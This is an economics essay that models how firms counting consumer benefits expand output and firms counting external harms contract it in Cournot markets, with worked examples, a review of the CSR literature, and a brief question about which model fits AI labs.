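# Mission-driven firms that count benefits and firms that count harms: how each competes, and which describes an AI lab

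## Two ways a firm can care about society

Economists use the term corporate social responsibility for whatever a company does for society or the environment beyond its legal duties. Some companies write a social aim into their by-laws. France created a legal status for these companies in 2019, the *entreprise à mission* (purpose-driven company). In June 2020 the food group Danone became the first large listed French company to adopt it (Breton, Crettez and Hayek, *Corporate Social Responsibility, Profits, and Welfare in a Duopolistic Market*, 2021). In the broad sense, a mission-driven firm is any firm whose objective includes something besides its own profit.

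How a mission affects a firm's sales depends on whom its managers care about. Two companies in the same trade can both sincerely call themselves responsible and still affect the market in opposite ways. A company whose managers care about customers charges less and sells more than one interested only in profit, while a company whose managers care about the people living downwind of its factory sells less.

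One company that tried selling more is the British drug maker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which set up a unit in 2010 to supply about 50 of the world's least developed countries. GSK's *Corporate Responsibility Report 2012* (2012) says the company capped the price of patented medicines there at 25% of the UK price, as long as that covered the cost of manufacture. GSK judged the unit's managers on the volume of medicine they sold, not on profit, and initially aimed to increase volume five-fold over five years, according to Pink Sheet's *Mixing Business And Philanthropy Yields Returns For Glaxo In Africa* (2013). Volume rose from 55 million units in 2010 to 82.5 million in 2012. The cost to GSK was a thinner margin, about 20% compared with its usual 32%, according to Reuters figures in Fierce Pharma's *GSK tries volume, goodwill, over margins in Africa*.

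This was partly a commercial decision. The head of the unit told Reuters that GSK expected these countries to grow richer and wanted to be there when they did. The company has also continued to commit publicly to low prices in poor countries. In June 2025 GSK and the Indian manufacturer Bharat Biotech promised to cut the price of the malaria vaccine RTS,S by more than half, to below $5 a dose, by 2028, as Jerving reported in *Price of first malaria vaccine to be slashed by more than half* (2025).

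*Corporate Social Responsibility, Environmental Emissions and Time-Consistent Taxation* (Villena and Quinteros, 2023) gives the car industry as an example of companies selling less, citing Volvo's confirmation in 2019 that it would give up diesel engines in favor of electric and hybrid ones. The example fits a bit loosely, because Volvo cut its output of diesel cars but a customer who wanted a Volvo could still buy one. Energy companies are a closer fit. Breton and colleagues mention Engie and Total as firms that spend money on telling customers about cuts in production, or on persuading them to consume less. But a company's managers can pursue a different objective from the one it states. Breton and colleagues also note that environmental associations were taking Total to court because, in the associations' view, its actions did not match its declared aims.

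### A market with two sellers

A small model is enough to show why the two kinds of concern work against each other. Suppose several firms sell the same product, and buyers don't care whose they get. The keenest buyer would pay a for a unit, the next a little less, and so on down. If the firms together sell Q units, the price that clears the market is

p = a − Q

so each extra unit lowers the price by one dollar for everybody. A unit costs c dollars to make. Most results depend only on the gap between the two, μ = a − c, which measures the size of the market. Let a be 20 and c be 8, so that μ is 12.

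*Profit* is the margin over cost times the number of units sold. A firm that sells q units earns (p − c)·q, or (μ − Q)·q.

*Consumer surplus* is the most buyers would be willing to pay minus what they do pay, summed over all units sold. At a price of 12, someone who would have paid 20 gains 8, someone who would have paid 15 gains 3, and the last buyer gains almost nothing. On a graph, these gains fill a triangle with height Q and base Q, so consumer surplus is Q²/2.

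*External harm* is damage to people who neither buy nor sell the product, such as neighbors who breathe a factory's smoke. Each unit causes d dollars of this harm. Neither the price nor the cost c includes it, so a firm that looks only at its accounts would not notice it.

*Social welfare* adds everything up: consumer surplus plus the profits of all firms, minus the harm. (Villena and Quinteros also include the revenue from a pollution tax, but what the government collects the firms have paid, so the tax drops out of the sum.)

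In *Cournot competition*, rival firms choose their quantities at the same time, and total output determines the price. Each firm picks its best quantity given what it expects the others to sell. The market is in equilibrium when these expectations are right, so no firm would gain by changing its own quantity.

Suppose two identical firms both maximize profit. If one expects the other to sell 4 units, its own profit from selling q units is (12 − 4 − q)·q. It earns 15 dollars by selling 3 units, 16 by selling 4, and 15 by selling 5. Its best reply to 4 is therefore 4, and the same is true for the other firm because they are identical. In general, a firm's best reply is half of the market its rival leaves, or (μ − rival's output)/2, where μ is 12 in this example. If the firms keep replying to each other, their outputs approach 4 from almost any starting point. For example, the best reply to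 6 is 3, the best reply to 3 is 4.5, and the best reply to 4.5 is 3.75.

In the baseline, each firm sells 4 units at a margin of 4 dollars over cost and earns 16 dollars. Total output is 8 units and consumer surplus is 32 dollars. Social welfare is 64 − 8d, so it falls as the product becomes more harmful.

The two firms could both earn more by selling only 3 units each, which would raise the margin to 6 and each firm's profit to 18. But a firm that expects its rival to stop at 3 can sell 4.5 and earn 20.25, so such an understanding tends not to last. An extra unit lowers the price of every unit on sale, but the firm that sells it loses money only on its own units, while the rival bears the rest of the loss.

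With N firms in place of two, each sells μ/(N + 1). Planer-Friedrich and Sahm (2017), in *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility*, use the same baseline with the market size set to 1. For a market size of 12 it gives:

| Number of firms | Output per firm | Total output | Margin over cost | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 | 32 |
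| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 9 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 50 |
| 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 60.5 |

From society's point of view, profit-maximizers in such a market make two mistakes. To keep the price up, they hold back units that buyers value above cost, which pushes output too low. They also ignore the harm and so sell units they should not, which pushes output too high. One firm can therefore claim to be correcting the market by selling more, while another can claim the same by selling less.

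### One objective with two weights

A single formula covers both kinds of firm. Write π for the firm's own profit, q for its own output and CS for consumer surplus. The *mixed objective* is

V = π + β·CS − α·d·q

The weight β is how much a dollar of gain to consumers counts for the firm, and α is how much a dollar of harm to outsiders counts. A weight of 0 means the firm ignores that gain or harm, and a weight of 1 means it treats each dollar as if it were its own. When both weights are 0, the formula reduces to profit.

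A firm has the *benefit-valuing objective*, V = π + β·CS, when α = 0, and the *harm-internalizing objective*, V = π − α·d·q, when β = 0. Villena and Quinteros similarly classify firms as consumer-friendly, environmentally friendly or both.

Suppose both firms sell 4 units, as in the baseline, and one adopts a benefit-valuing objective with β at one half. If it raises output to 5 units, its profit falls from 16 to 15, but consumer surplus rises from 32 to 40.5. Its objective rises from 32 to 35.25, so it will want to expand. Suppose instead that it has a harm-internalizing objective, that each unit does 2 dollars of harm, and that the firm counts all of it. If it cuts output to 3 units, its profit again falls from 16 to 15, but the harm it does falls from 8 to 6. Its objective rises from 8 to 9, so it will want to contract. Both calculations hold the rival's output at 4 units. A real rival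 would respond, and the market would settle at different quantities.

In the formula, CS is the surplus of every buyer in the market, including the rival's customers, but the harm term covers only the firm's own units. Both are modeling choices, and economists have tried others. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm mention work in which a firm counts only the surplus of its own customers, and Villena and Quinteros have their firm count the damage from the whole market. If each unit does a fixed amount of harm and the rival's output doesn't change, the firm acts the same whether it counts its own harm or the total. The choice starts to matter once the firm expects the rival to react.

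The weight α and the harm d also enter the formula only as a product, so a firm that counts half of a $4 harm behaves exactly like a firm that counts all of a $2 harm. An observer who sees only output therefore can't tell whether a company cares a little about a large danger or a lot about a small one. Because only the product matters, Breton and colleagues combine the two into a single number. They start with a firm that puts some weight on profit and some on emissions, and show that its objective amounts to profit minus a fixed charge on every unit it makes.

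### Where the two objectives come from

Most of the economic literature on corporate social responsibility (CSR) counts only consumer surplus. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm call this "a standard way of modeling CSR", and Villena and Quinteros report that earlier work typically defines a responsible firm by its profit plus some fraction of consumer surplus.

Part of the explanation is that the objective fitted into an older line of research. In the 1980s, economists studying strategic delegation showed that owners who want only profit can gain by hiring a manager who wants something else. If rivals know that a manager wants high output, they expect the firm to produce a lot, so they cut their own output. A publicly known concern for consumers has the same effect. The economist David Baron gave the name "strategic CSR" to social responsibility that a firm adopts because it is profitable, and Planer-Friedrich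 and Sahm use GSK's unit as their opening example of it.

A firm gains less from putting weight on consumer surplus when its rivals do the same. In Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's model of a Cournot market, each firm chooses its own weight on consumer surplus before it chooses how much to sell. Every firm picks a positive weight and earns less than if none had. With two firms and a market size of 12, their formula gives a weight of about 0.22. Each firm then sells about 4.7 units instead of 4 and earns about 12.3 dollars instead of 16. Consumers benefit even if no firm cares about them, at least as long as the number of firms stays the same.

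Two firms can have the same objective for different reasons. Villena and Quinteros take the weights as given and treat responsibility as a cost the firm is willing to bear. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm treat it as a commitment the firm makes to increase its profit. Given the same weights, both firms sell the same amount. They differ once the weights no longer raise profit, because a firm that adopted them for profit then has good reason to drop them.

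A second strand of the literature adds pollution. In *Corporate Social Responsibility in a Mixed Oligopoly*, Lambertini and Tampieri (2011) defined a firm that counts both consumer surplus and its own share of the damage, and much later work has followed them. Their review in *On the private and social incentives to adopt environmentally and socially responsible practices* (2023) lists eleven papers that combine responsible firms with environmental questions. The firm counts both consumer surplus and emissions in seven of them, only consumer surplus in two, and only emissions in two. Because the review selected papers on environmental questions, it doesn't represent the whole literature, but it suggests that firms counting only harm are the least studied of the three types. Breton and colleagues, who are among those studying such firms, note in a footnote that policies based on consumer surplus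 usually have the opposite effect on output.

Unlike the simple model here, theirs assumes that buyers will pay more for a product when its maker commits to a social aim, so a higher price may make up for the sales a firm gives up. Other economists base their whole account of corporate responsibility on such buyers. In the simple model, buyers care only about price, which separates the effects of the two weights from those of a good reputation.

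The companies that develop the most capable AI systems, usually called AI labs, raise the same problem in a sharper form, though none of this economics was written about AI. Suppose the people who run a lab expect its technology to do a lot of good for its users, but also believe it carries some risk of catastrophe for everyone, including people who never bought anything from the lab. Concern for the benefits gives them a reason to build more and release it sooner, while concern for the risk gives them a reason to hold back. A lab could have either concern or both, in any proportion, and still describe itself as working for humanity. Which of these objectives, if any, fits what the labs say and do?

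## How the two terms move output and where they cancel

At a firm's best output, selling slightly more would neither raise nor lower its objective. Economists call the equation for this the *first-order condition*. We derive it for the mixed objective, V = π + β·CS − α·d·q, by working out how one more unit changes profit, consumer surplus and harm when rivals' output is fixed.

The firm earns the margin over cost on the extra unit. But that unit also lowers the market price by a dollar, which the firm loses on each of the q units it was already selling. Its profit therefore changes by the margin minus q.

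With the lower price, everyone who was already buying pays a dollar less, whichever firm they buy from, so consumer surplus rises by Q dollars, which the firm values at β·Q. The person who buys the extra unit gains almost nothing, since they pay about what it is worth to them. Harm rises by d dollars, which the firm counts as a loss of α·d.

At the best output these changes add up to zero:

margin − q + β·Q − α·d = 0

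(The equation is about very small changes. A whole extra unit in a market of 8 raises consumer surplus by 8.5 dollars, not 8.)

For a profit-maximizer, only the first two terms exist, so it sells until its output equals its margin, which is why each firm in the baseline sells 4 units at a margin of 4. The other two terms act like a subsidy and a tax. A firm that values benefits acts as if it were paid β·Q dollars for every unit it sold, and a firm that internalizes harm acts as if it owed α·d dollars on every unit. *On the evolutionary interplay between environmental CSR and emission tax* (Iannucci and Tampieri, 2023) also describes such a firm as taxing itself, and its formulas for N firms give the same outputs as this equation.

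The self-imposed tax is a fixed sum per unit, but the subsidy grows with the market. The more the rival sells, the more buyers there are who would gain from a lower price. This changes how the firm reacts to competition. If r is the output of a single rival, the mission-driven firm's best reply is

q = (μ − α·d − (1 − β)·r) / (2 − β)

When the rival sells one more unit, a profit-maximizer cuts its own output by half a unit. A firm with β at one half cuts only a third of a unit, and a firm with β at 1 cuts nothing. So concern for consumers makes a firm larger and also reduces how much it cuts back when the rival expands. The weight on harm to outsiders lowers the firm's output by the same amount whatever the rival does.

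The rival cares only about profit, so its best reply is still (μ − q)/2, and it cuts half a unit for every unit the mission-driven firm adds. The added unit lowers the price, making the rival's last few units unprofitable. If the mission-driven firm withdraws a unit, the price rises and the rival adds half a unit. The rival doesn't need to share the mission or know the reason for it, as long as it correctly predicts how much the other firm will sell.

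### Four missions against the same rival

Putting the two best replies together gives the equilibrium of the duopoly:

mission-driven firm: q = ((1 + β)·μ − 2·α·d) / (3 − β)

rival: r = ((1 − β)·μ + α·d) / (3 − β)

Take the market from before, with μ at 12, and let each unit do 6 dollars of harm.

| Weights of the mission-driven firm | Its output | Rival's output | Margin | Its profit | Rival's profit |
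|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0, α = 0 (baseline) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| β = 1/2, α = 0 | 7.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 17.28 | 5.76 |
| β = 0, α = 1/2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| β = 1/2, α = 1/2 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 17.28 | 12.96 |
| β = 1/2, α = 5/6 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 14.08 | 19.36 |

The benefit-valuing firm in the second row would sell about 6.7 units if its rival stayed at 4. But the rival cuts its output, so the firm expands further, and they settle at 7.2 units for the firm and 2.4 for the rival. The harm-internalizing firm in the third row would cut to 2.5 units if its rival stayed at 4. But the rival expands, so the firm cuts further, to 2.

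The last two rows describe firms with both concerns. The firm that gives them equal weight still sells more than a profit-maximizer would, but raising α to five sixths makes it sell less than one.

The firm earns 17.28 dollars both when it ignores harm and when it counts half of it. Once the rival has adjusted, the firm's profit is q·(12 − q)/2, where q is the number of units the firm sells. Profit peaks at 18 dollars when the firm sells 6 units, and the outputs in the two cases, 4.8 and 7.2 units, are equally far from that peak. Between 4 and 8 units, the firm earns more than the 16 dollars it would make as a profit-maximizer, which is the same gain that owners get from strategic delegation.

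If the firm doesn't count harm, the most profitable weight on consumer surplus is one third, and any weight above 0.6 earns it less than no weight would. Planer-Friedrich and Sahm's weight of about 0.22 is lower because both firms in their model put weight on consumer surplus.

### Where the two terms cancel

There is a quick way to find the weights at which a mission-driven firm behaves exactly like a profit-maximizer. Start from the baseline. Every firm's margin equals its output there, so the first two terms of the first-order condition already cancel. The mission-driven firm has no reason to move if the other two cancel as well, that is, if α·d equals β·Q. Total output in the baseline is μ·N/(N + 1), which gives the *tipping condition*:

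α·d = β·μ·N / (N + 1)

The firm sells less than a profit-maximizer if the left side is larger, and more if the right side is larger. In the example, β·Q is half of 8, or 4 dollars, and the harm term is 6α, so the two cancel when α is two thirds. A firm with those weights sells 4 units at a margin of 4, and nobody could tell from its sales or profits that it had a mission. The condition stays the same if several firms in the market share these weights, because none of them has a reason to leave the baseline.

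The two terms do not necessarily cancel when their weights are equal. With β and α both at one half, the firm in the example expands because an extra unit gives buyers 8 dollars and costs outsiders only 6.

Those 8 dollars come from a lower price, however, so sellers lose what buyers gain. Half of the loss falls on the firm, which already counts it in its profit. The other half falls on the rival, and the firm doesn't count it. So the tipping condition marks where a firm with a mission acts like a firm without one, but we can't use it to judge whether the firm's output is good for social welfare.

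### Larger markets and more rivals

The right side of the tipping condition grows with μ and N, so a larger market and more rivals each favor expansion. The table shows how heavily a firm with β at one half would have to weigh harm for the two terms to cancel, again with 6 dollars of harm per unit.

| Number of firms | μ = 6 | μ = 12 | μ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
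| 5 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 1.83 |

A value above 1 means that the firm expands even if it treats every dollar of harm as its own.

In a larger market, the price cut from an extra unit applies to more units and so is worth more, while the harm from the extra unit stays at 6 dollars. The firm with β at one half and α at five sixths sold 3.2 units in the duopoly, where a profit-maximizer would sell 4. If μ rises to 15, it sells 5 units, the same as a profit-maximizer. If μ rises to 24, it sells 10.4 units, compared with 8 for a profit-maximizer. As the market shrinks, its output falls faster than a profit-maximizer's, and it stops selling once μ falls below about 6.7. The firm's weights are the same throughout, and only buyers' demand or firms' production costs have changed.

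A large market favors expansion if "large" means a high μ, that is, a product that buyers value highly or that is cheap to make. Having more buyers does not have the same effect. If the number of buyers doubles and the new ones are just like the old, each firm sells twice as much, but an extra unit lowers the price by only half as much. The gain to buyers from an extra unit is therefore unchanged, and so is the tipping condition.

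More rivals work in the same direction as a higher μ, but less powerfully. With N − 1 profit-maximizing rivals, the mission-driven firm sells

q = (μ·(1 + β·(N − 1)) − N·α·d) / (N + 1 − β)

The firm with α at five sixths sells less than a profit-maximizer would in a duopoly. In a market of five firms it sells the same 2 units as a profit-maximizer, and in a market of eleven it sells about 1.5 units instead of 1. With many rivals, its own customers are a small part of the market, so it bears little of the loss from a price cut but still counts the gain to everyone who buys. But going from a monopoly to a market with countless firms can at most double the right side of the tipping condition, because N/(N + 1) rises only from one half toward 1.

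Both results also depend on demand being a straight line. Suppose a 1% rise in price always cuts sales by 2%, and the unit cost is still 8 dollars. The gain to buyers from an extra unit is then always half the price. If everybody's willingness to pay doubles, the profit-maximizing firms sell more at the same price as before, so the tipping point does not move. More rivals lower the price, which now gives the firm less reason to expand. With β at one half, the harm term that cancels the benefit term is 4 dollars for a monopolist, 2.67 in a duopoly and 2.22 with five firms. Straight-line demand is standard in this literature because it makes the algebra easy, not because it has been found to describe real buyers.

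### What the published models prove

The tipping condition for N firms comes from the algebra of the simple model, but the claim that large markets favor expansion is an established result in the literature. Lambertini and Tampieri (2015), in *Incentives, performance and desirability of socially responsible firms in a Cournot oligopoly*, studied a polluting industry in which one firm has the mixed objective and the others maximize profit. In a large enough market, the mission-driven firm produces more than its competitors and earns higher profits. The result also holds when the government levies a socially optimal tax on pollution. The abstract of their 2011 working paper on the same question claimed higher profits with no condition on market size, so the 2015 paper narrowed the claim.

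In the simple model, every firm sells at the same price and has the same unit cost, so a firm that sells more also earns more. A mission-driven firm therefore both outsells and outearns its rivals once it passes the tipping point.

But a firm with a mission can earn more than its rivals and still earn less than it would without one. Suppose one firm in the duopoly puts a weight of 0.8 on consumer surplus and none on harm. It sells 9.8 units and earns 10.7 dollars, while its rival sells 1.1 units and earns 1.2 dollars. If the firm had maximized profit, it would have earned 16 dollars. A larger market doesn't help such a firm. As μ grows, the harm term matters less, and any firm with β above 0.6 ends up earning more than its rival but less than it could have. So a result about profits relative to competitors doesn't show that the mission raises the firm's own profit.

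A firm that puts full weight on consumer surplus and none on harm drives the price down to cost, the rival leaves, and nobody earns anything. Such a firm can make money if it also counts harm. If it charges itself 3 dollars of harm per unit, it sells 9 units at a margin of 1.5 dollars and earns 13.5 dollars. Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Regulation, Market Power, and Socially Responsible Firms*, find something similar for a firm that maximizes social welfare and has to break even. Its self-imposed charge keeps its price above its production cost, and the margin helps pay its fixed costs. If the margin can't cover them, the firm has to act as though it cared more about profit, and it pollutes more per unit than it would like.

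The balance of the two terms also affects whether a market with both kinds of firm can last. Lambertini and Tampieri (2011), in *On the Stability of Mixed Oligopoly Equilibria with CSR Firms*, found that a duopoly with one of each is stable when production pollutes little and the mission-driven firm puts a high weight on consumers. In the simple model, the mission-driven firm outsells its rival under these same conditions.

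### The same result when firms build capacity

The models so far treat competition as a single decision. *CSR in an Asymmetric Duopoly with Environmental Externality* (Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri, 2016) models it over time. The mission-driven firm again sells more, builds more capacity and earns more than its rival if the market is large enough.

In the working paper version of *CSR in an Asymmetric Duopoly with Environmental Externalities* (Lambertini, Palestini and Tampieri, 2014), each firm turns the output it doesn't sell into new capacity, which gradually wears out. Sales add to a stock of pollution that fades at a constant rate. The mission-driven firm dislikes this stock, values consumer surplus, and can spend money on research that reduces emissions. The profit-maximizing firm spends nothing on this research because it would gain nothing from it.

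Once the market has settled down, the duopoly formulas above give the outputs, with the firm's valuation of all the future damage from one unit in place of α·d. That valuation is the yearly harm the firm perceives, divided by the sum of the rate at which the pollution fades and the rate at which the firm discounts the future.

Suppose the firm initially values the harm from one unit's pollution at 50 cents a year, 5% of the pollution fades each year, and the firm discounts the future at 5%. The charge is then 0.5 / (0.05 + 0.05), or $5 a unit. With β at one half and μ at 12, the tipping point is $4, so the firm holds back. If the pollution faded at 20% a year instead, the charge would be $2 and the same firm would expand. Managers who care equally about outsiders can therefore be on opposite sides of the tipping point because one group is more patient or because the damage lasts longer in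 one industry than in another.

Lambertini and colleagues derive two thresholds for market size. Above the lower one, the mission-driven firm has more capacity than its rival. Capacity is proportional to sales in the long run, so this threshold is the tipping condition for two firms, solved for μ:

μ = 3·α·d / (2·β)

The threshold for higher profit is above the threshold for higher sales, because the mission-driven firm has to pay for its research. Between the two thresholds, it sells more than its rival but earns less.

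The working paper's introduction and conclusion describe this middle range in reverse, with the firm earning more on less capacity. The formal proposition must be the correct version, because both firms sell at the same margin, and a firm that sells less and also pays for research can't earn more.

The paper also states that the mission induces the rival to take account of pollution and consumer surplus. This is true only in the odd sense that the rival produces more when the other firm worries about pollution and less when the other firm values consumers.

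Lambertini and colleagues say large markets have an advantage because consumer surplus grows with the square of output. Harm in their model grows only in proportion to output. The result therefore depends as much on how harm grows with output as on how benefits do.

### When harm grows faster than output

For some kinds of harm a fixed amount per unit is a poor description. A river may carry off a little waste without much damage and die from a lot of it. Suppose that harm, too, grows with the square of total output, so that total harm is δ·Q²/2, where δ measures how steeply the damage rises. If the firm counts all of it, its objective becomes

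V = π + β·Q²/2 − α·δ·Q²/2 = π + (β − α·δ)·Q²/2

The two concerns combine into a single weight on consumer surplus, β − α·δ, and the firm acts like a benefit-valuing firm with that weight. It expands output if β is larger than α·δ and holds back if β is smaller. Neither μ nor the number of rivals appears in the comparison, so a firm that holds back in a small market also holds back in a large one.

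The number of buyers now matters, though it made no difference when harm per unit was fixed. If the number of buyers doubles, an extra unit lowers the price by half as much, while total pollution doubles. The firm then expands only if half of β is larger than α·δ, so having more buyers favors contraction.

Harm can also grow faster than the square of output. If it grows with the cube, the extra harm from one more unit rises with Q², while the extra benefit rises only with Q. Harm eventually overtakes benefit, so a large market makes the firm hold back output.

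The next table shows how much a firm with β and α both at one half produces against one profit-maximizing rival, in markets of three sizes. I set the harm so that an extra unit does 6 dollars of damage when total output is 8, whichever way harm grows with output.

| How total harm grows | μ = 6 | μ = 12 | μ = 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to output | 1.2 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| With the square of output | 2.3 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
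| With the cube of output | 2.9 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| Output of a profit-maximizer, for comparison | 2.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

At μ = 12 the three versions are almost indistinguishable. At μ = 24 their predictions range from the firm selling 50% more than a profit-maximizer to selling 25% less. The first row is Lambertini and Tampieri's result, in which the firm contracts output in the small market and expands it in the large one, and the third row shows the reverse.

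The first few units could also cause most of the harm, with later ones adding little. Large markets would then favor expansion even more strongly than in the first row, because an extra unit would do less damage as the market grew.

*Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2025) gives numerical examples of how output depends on the way harm grows with emissions. In its duopoly, one firm maximizes profit and the other maximizes social welfare, counting the emissions of both. The products differ slightly, buyers mildly dislike emissions, and firms can choose cleaner but more expensive production. Two profit-maximizing firms would sell 9.2 units each. If harm is proportional to emissions, the welfare-maximizing firm sells 15.4 units. If harm grows with the square of emissions, it sells 15.1 units when the damage rises gently and leaves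 the market when the damage rises ten times as steeply.

This is a weak test of how the shape of the harm matters, because making the damage rise ten times as steeply also makes it ten times as large. At the outputs of two profit-minded firms, the harm from an extra unit goes from about 4 dollars to about 44, in a market where nobody would pay more than 25 for it. A firm that cares about outsiders would want to leave such a market whatever the shape of the harm. When the damage from an extra unit is about the same, as in the gentle case, the shape hardly affects the result, just as in the middle column of the table. To isolate the effect of the shape, one has to keep the harm function fixed and change the size of the market.

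### Counting all the benefit but only some of the harm

Most of these models share the mixed objective's lopsided counting. They include every buyer's surplus but only the firm's own pollution. Lambertini and colleagues leave out the rivals' pollution on the grounds that a firm can directly influence only its own production. That is partly reasonable, but a firm doesn't control how much its rivals' customers buy either, and the models count those customers' surplus in full.

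If the harm per unit is fixed, a firm that takes its rivals' output as given acts the same whether it counts only its own harm or the total. For example, Lambertini and colleagues describe the firm in their 2014 model as internalizing its own share of the pollution, but its objective includes the stock of pollution from both firms.

When harm rises faster than output, a firm's output depends heavily on whether it counts total harm or only the harm from its own pollution. Suppose harm grows with the square of output, δ is 0.75, β is one half, and the firm gives harm its full weight, so that α is 1. If the firm counts total harm, it sells about 2.8 units in the duopoly, well below the baseline of 4. If it counts only its own pollution, valued at δ·q²/2 as if nobody else polluted, it sells 4.5 units, which is above the baseline.

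The difference arises because the firm treats its waste as the first to enter the river, when the rival's waste is already there, so each unit of its own does more damage than it thinks. In general, a firm that counts harm this way contracts only if α·δ exceeds N·β, while a firm that counts total harm contracts whenever α·δ exceeds β. The error grows with the number of polluters, so it is largest in industries where each firm can most easily say that its own contribution is small.

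Dividing the harm more fairly reduces the error but does not remove it. If each firm counts a share of total harm equal to its share of total output, the firm in a duopoly lowers its output once α·δ is more than four thirds of β.

One could also remove the imbalance from the other side and let the firm count only the surplus of its own customers. Suppose they get a share of consumer surplus equal to the firm's share of sales. With a fixed harm per unit, the tipping condition becomes

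α·d = β·μ / 2

When the firm counts only its own customers' gains, the number of rivals no longer affects whether it expands or holds back. More rivals favored expansion only because the firm was also counting the gains of rivals' customers. Market size still matters, but the threshold for holding back is lower. In the duopoly with μ at 12 and 6 dollars of harm per unit, the firm with β at one half now reaches the tipping point when α is one half, not two thirds. A firm with equal weights now sells exactly as much as a profit-maximizer, whereas it sold 4.8 units when it counted every buyer in the market.

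## Reducing harm without reducing output

In the simple model, a firm can do less harm only by selling less. Real companies also fit filters, treat their waste or buy cleaner machinery. Economists call these measures *abatement*.

Suppose each unit of output creates one unit of emissions, and the mission-driven firm can remove z units of them at a cost of θ·z²/2 dollars. A high θ means the technology is expensive. The firm then emits q − z, and its objective becomes

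V = π − θ·z²/2 + β·CS − α·d·(q − z)

where π is now profit before paying for abatement. Removing one more unit costs θ·z dollars, which rises with z because the firm does the easy cleaning first. It also spares outsiders d dollars of harm, which the firm counts as α·d. The firm keeps cleaning until the two are equal:

z = α·d / θ

Output doesn't appear in this formula, nor does abatement appear in the first-order condition for output. However much the firm has already removed, the next unit it sells adds a full unit of emissions, so it still counts α·d against that unit. It therefore sells exactly as much as it would without a filter. A rival that cares only about profit removes nothing if emissions aren't taxed.

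The firm with β and α both at one half and 6 dollars of harm per unit sells 4.8 units, compared with its rival's 3.6. The firm also removes 3/θ units of emissions.

| Cost of abatement | Firm's emissions | Total emissions | Firm's profit after abatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No abatement possible | 4.8 | 8.4 | 17.28 |
| θ = 10 | 4.5 | 8.1 | 16.83 |
| θ = 5 | 4.2 | 7.8 | 16.38 |
| θ = 3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 15.78 |
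| θ = 2 | 3.3 | 6.9 | 15.03 |
| Two profit-maximizers, for comparison | 4 | 8 | 16 |

At θ = 5 the firm counts harm sincerely and is the only one paying to reduce it. It still emits 4.2 units, compared with 3.6 for its rival and 4 for a profit-maximizer in its place. But total emissions are slightly below the baseline, because the firm's extra sales replace some of its rival's. Total emissions exceed the baseline only when θ is above 7.5. At θ = 10, for example, total harm is $48.60 instead of $48.

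Without its concern for consumers, the firm would sell only 2 units and emit less than that.

The last column of the table is less encouraging, because at almost every θ where the mission raises the firm's profit, the firm also pollutes more than the profit-maximizer it replaced. The mission raises profit above 16 dollars when θ is above about 3.5, and it raises the firm's own emissions above 4 when θ is above 3.75.

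### Which missions survive

If firms adopt missions for profit, the missions that last may be the ones that help the environment least. Iannucci and Tampieri study this with a model in which firms can change type. Some firms maximize profit, and the others have the mixed objective, with a single charge per unit of emissions in place of α·d. All firms can abate, and all pay an emission tax τ. A profit-maximizing firm removes τ/θ units of emissions, and a mission-driven firm removes more because it adds its own charge to the tax.

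Firms drawn at random from a large population compete in each market. Each firm first picks the type with the higher expected profit, then chooses output and abatement according to that type's objective. The type that earns more becomes more common.

In the example above, at θ = 5, a firm facing a profit-maximizer earns $16.38 with the mission and $16 without it. If the rival has the mission, the firm earns $12.60 by having it too and $12.96 by not having it. The mission therefore raises profit only while it is uncommon, and the population settles at about half of each type. At θ = 2, the mission lowers profit against either kind of rival and dies out, although it would have reduced pollution most at this value. At θ = 10, it raises profit against both and spreads to every firm. Two firms with the mission together emit 8.4 units, more than the 8 from two profit-maximizers.

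Iannucci and Tampieri find the same three outcomes in a duopoly. A heavy weight on emissions leaves only profit-maximizers, low weights on both emissions and consumers leave only mission-driven firms, and a higher weight on consumers produces a mixture of the two. The boundaries between these outcomes are unreliable because the paper's profit formulas for two firms deduct the self-imposed charge as though the firm had paid it, which understates a mission-driven firm's profit. The formula for larger industries correctly leaves the charge out.

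With three to five firms the algebra becomes unmanageable, so the paper uses numerical examples. Profit-maximizers generally dominate, and mission-driven firms never take over completely. In the main example, with four firms, each mission-driven firm emits more than each profit-maximizer at every tax rate tried. A higher tax makes mission-driven firms rarer, because a firm that already charges itself is less able to bear another charge. Environmental damage is lowest, and social welfare highest, when about 80% of firms maximize profit and the rest have a mission. Iannucci and Tampieri conclude that missions harm the environment on their own but help when a tax makes every firm invest in abatement.

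The first half of that conclusion doesn't follow from the example. Without a tax, four profit-maximizers emit 0.56 units in total (the paper uses a market size of 0.7). If one of them adopts the mission, it emits 0.18, more than the 0.12 each rival emits, but the total still falls to 0.54. If all four adopt it, the total is 0.52.

The second half holds only over a limited range of taxes. By the paper's formulas, the least damaging mixture of mission-driven and profit-maximizing firms occurs at a tax of about 0.13, where total emissions are about 0.30. A slightly higher tax leaves no firms with missions, and emissions rise a little. Emissions fall again as the tax increases further, and at a tax of 0.2 four profit-maximizers emit a total of only 0.20, with higher social welfare too. A few mission-driven firms therefore help when the tax is modest, but a higher tax without them achieves lower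 emissions and higher welfare.

### A monopolist that pollutes more

A mission can raise pollution even when the firm has no rivals. With β at one half and α at one quarter, a monopolist in the simple model sells 7 units instead of 6. If θ is above 1.5, it cleans up less pollution than the extra unit creates.

Fukuda and Ouchida (2020), in *Corporate social responsibility (CSR) and the environment*, found such an effect in a monopoly that also faces an emission tax. As Lambertini and Tampieri (2023) describe the model, the firm first chooses how much to invest in abatement, the government then sets the tax that maximizes social welfare, and the firm finally chooses its output. Economists call such a tax time-consistent because the government sets it after the investment and so has no earlier promise to break. In this model, a stronger mission always raises social welfare but may also raise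 emissions, typically when the cost of abatement and the damage from pollution both rise steeply.

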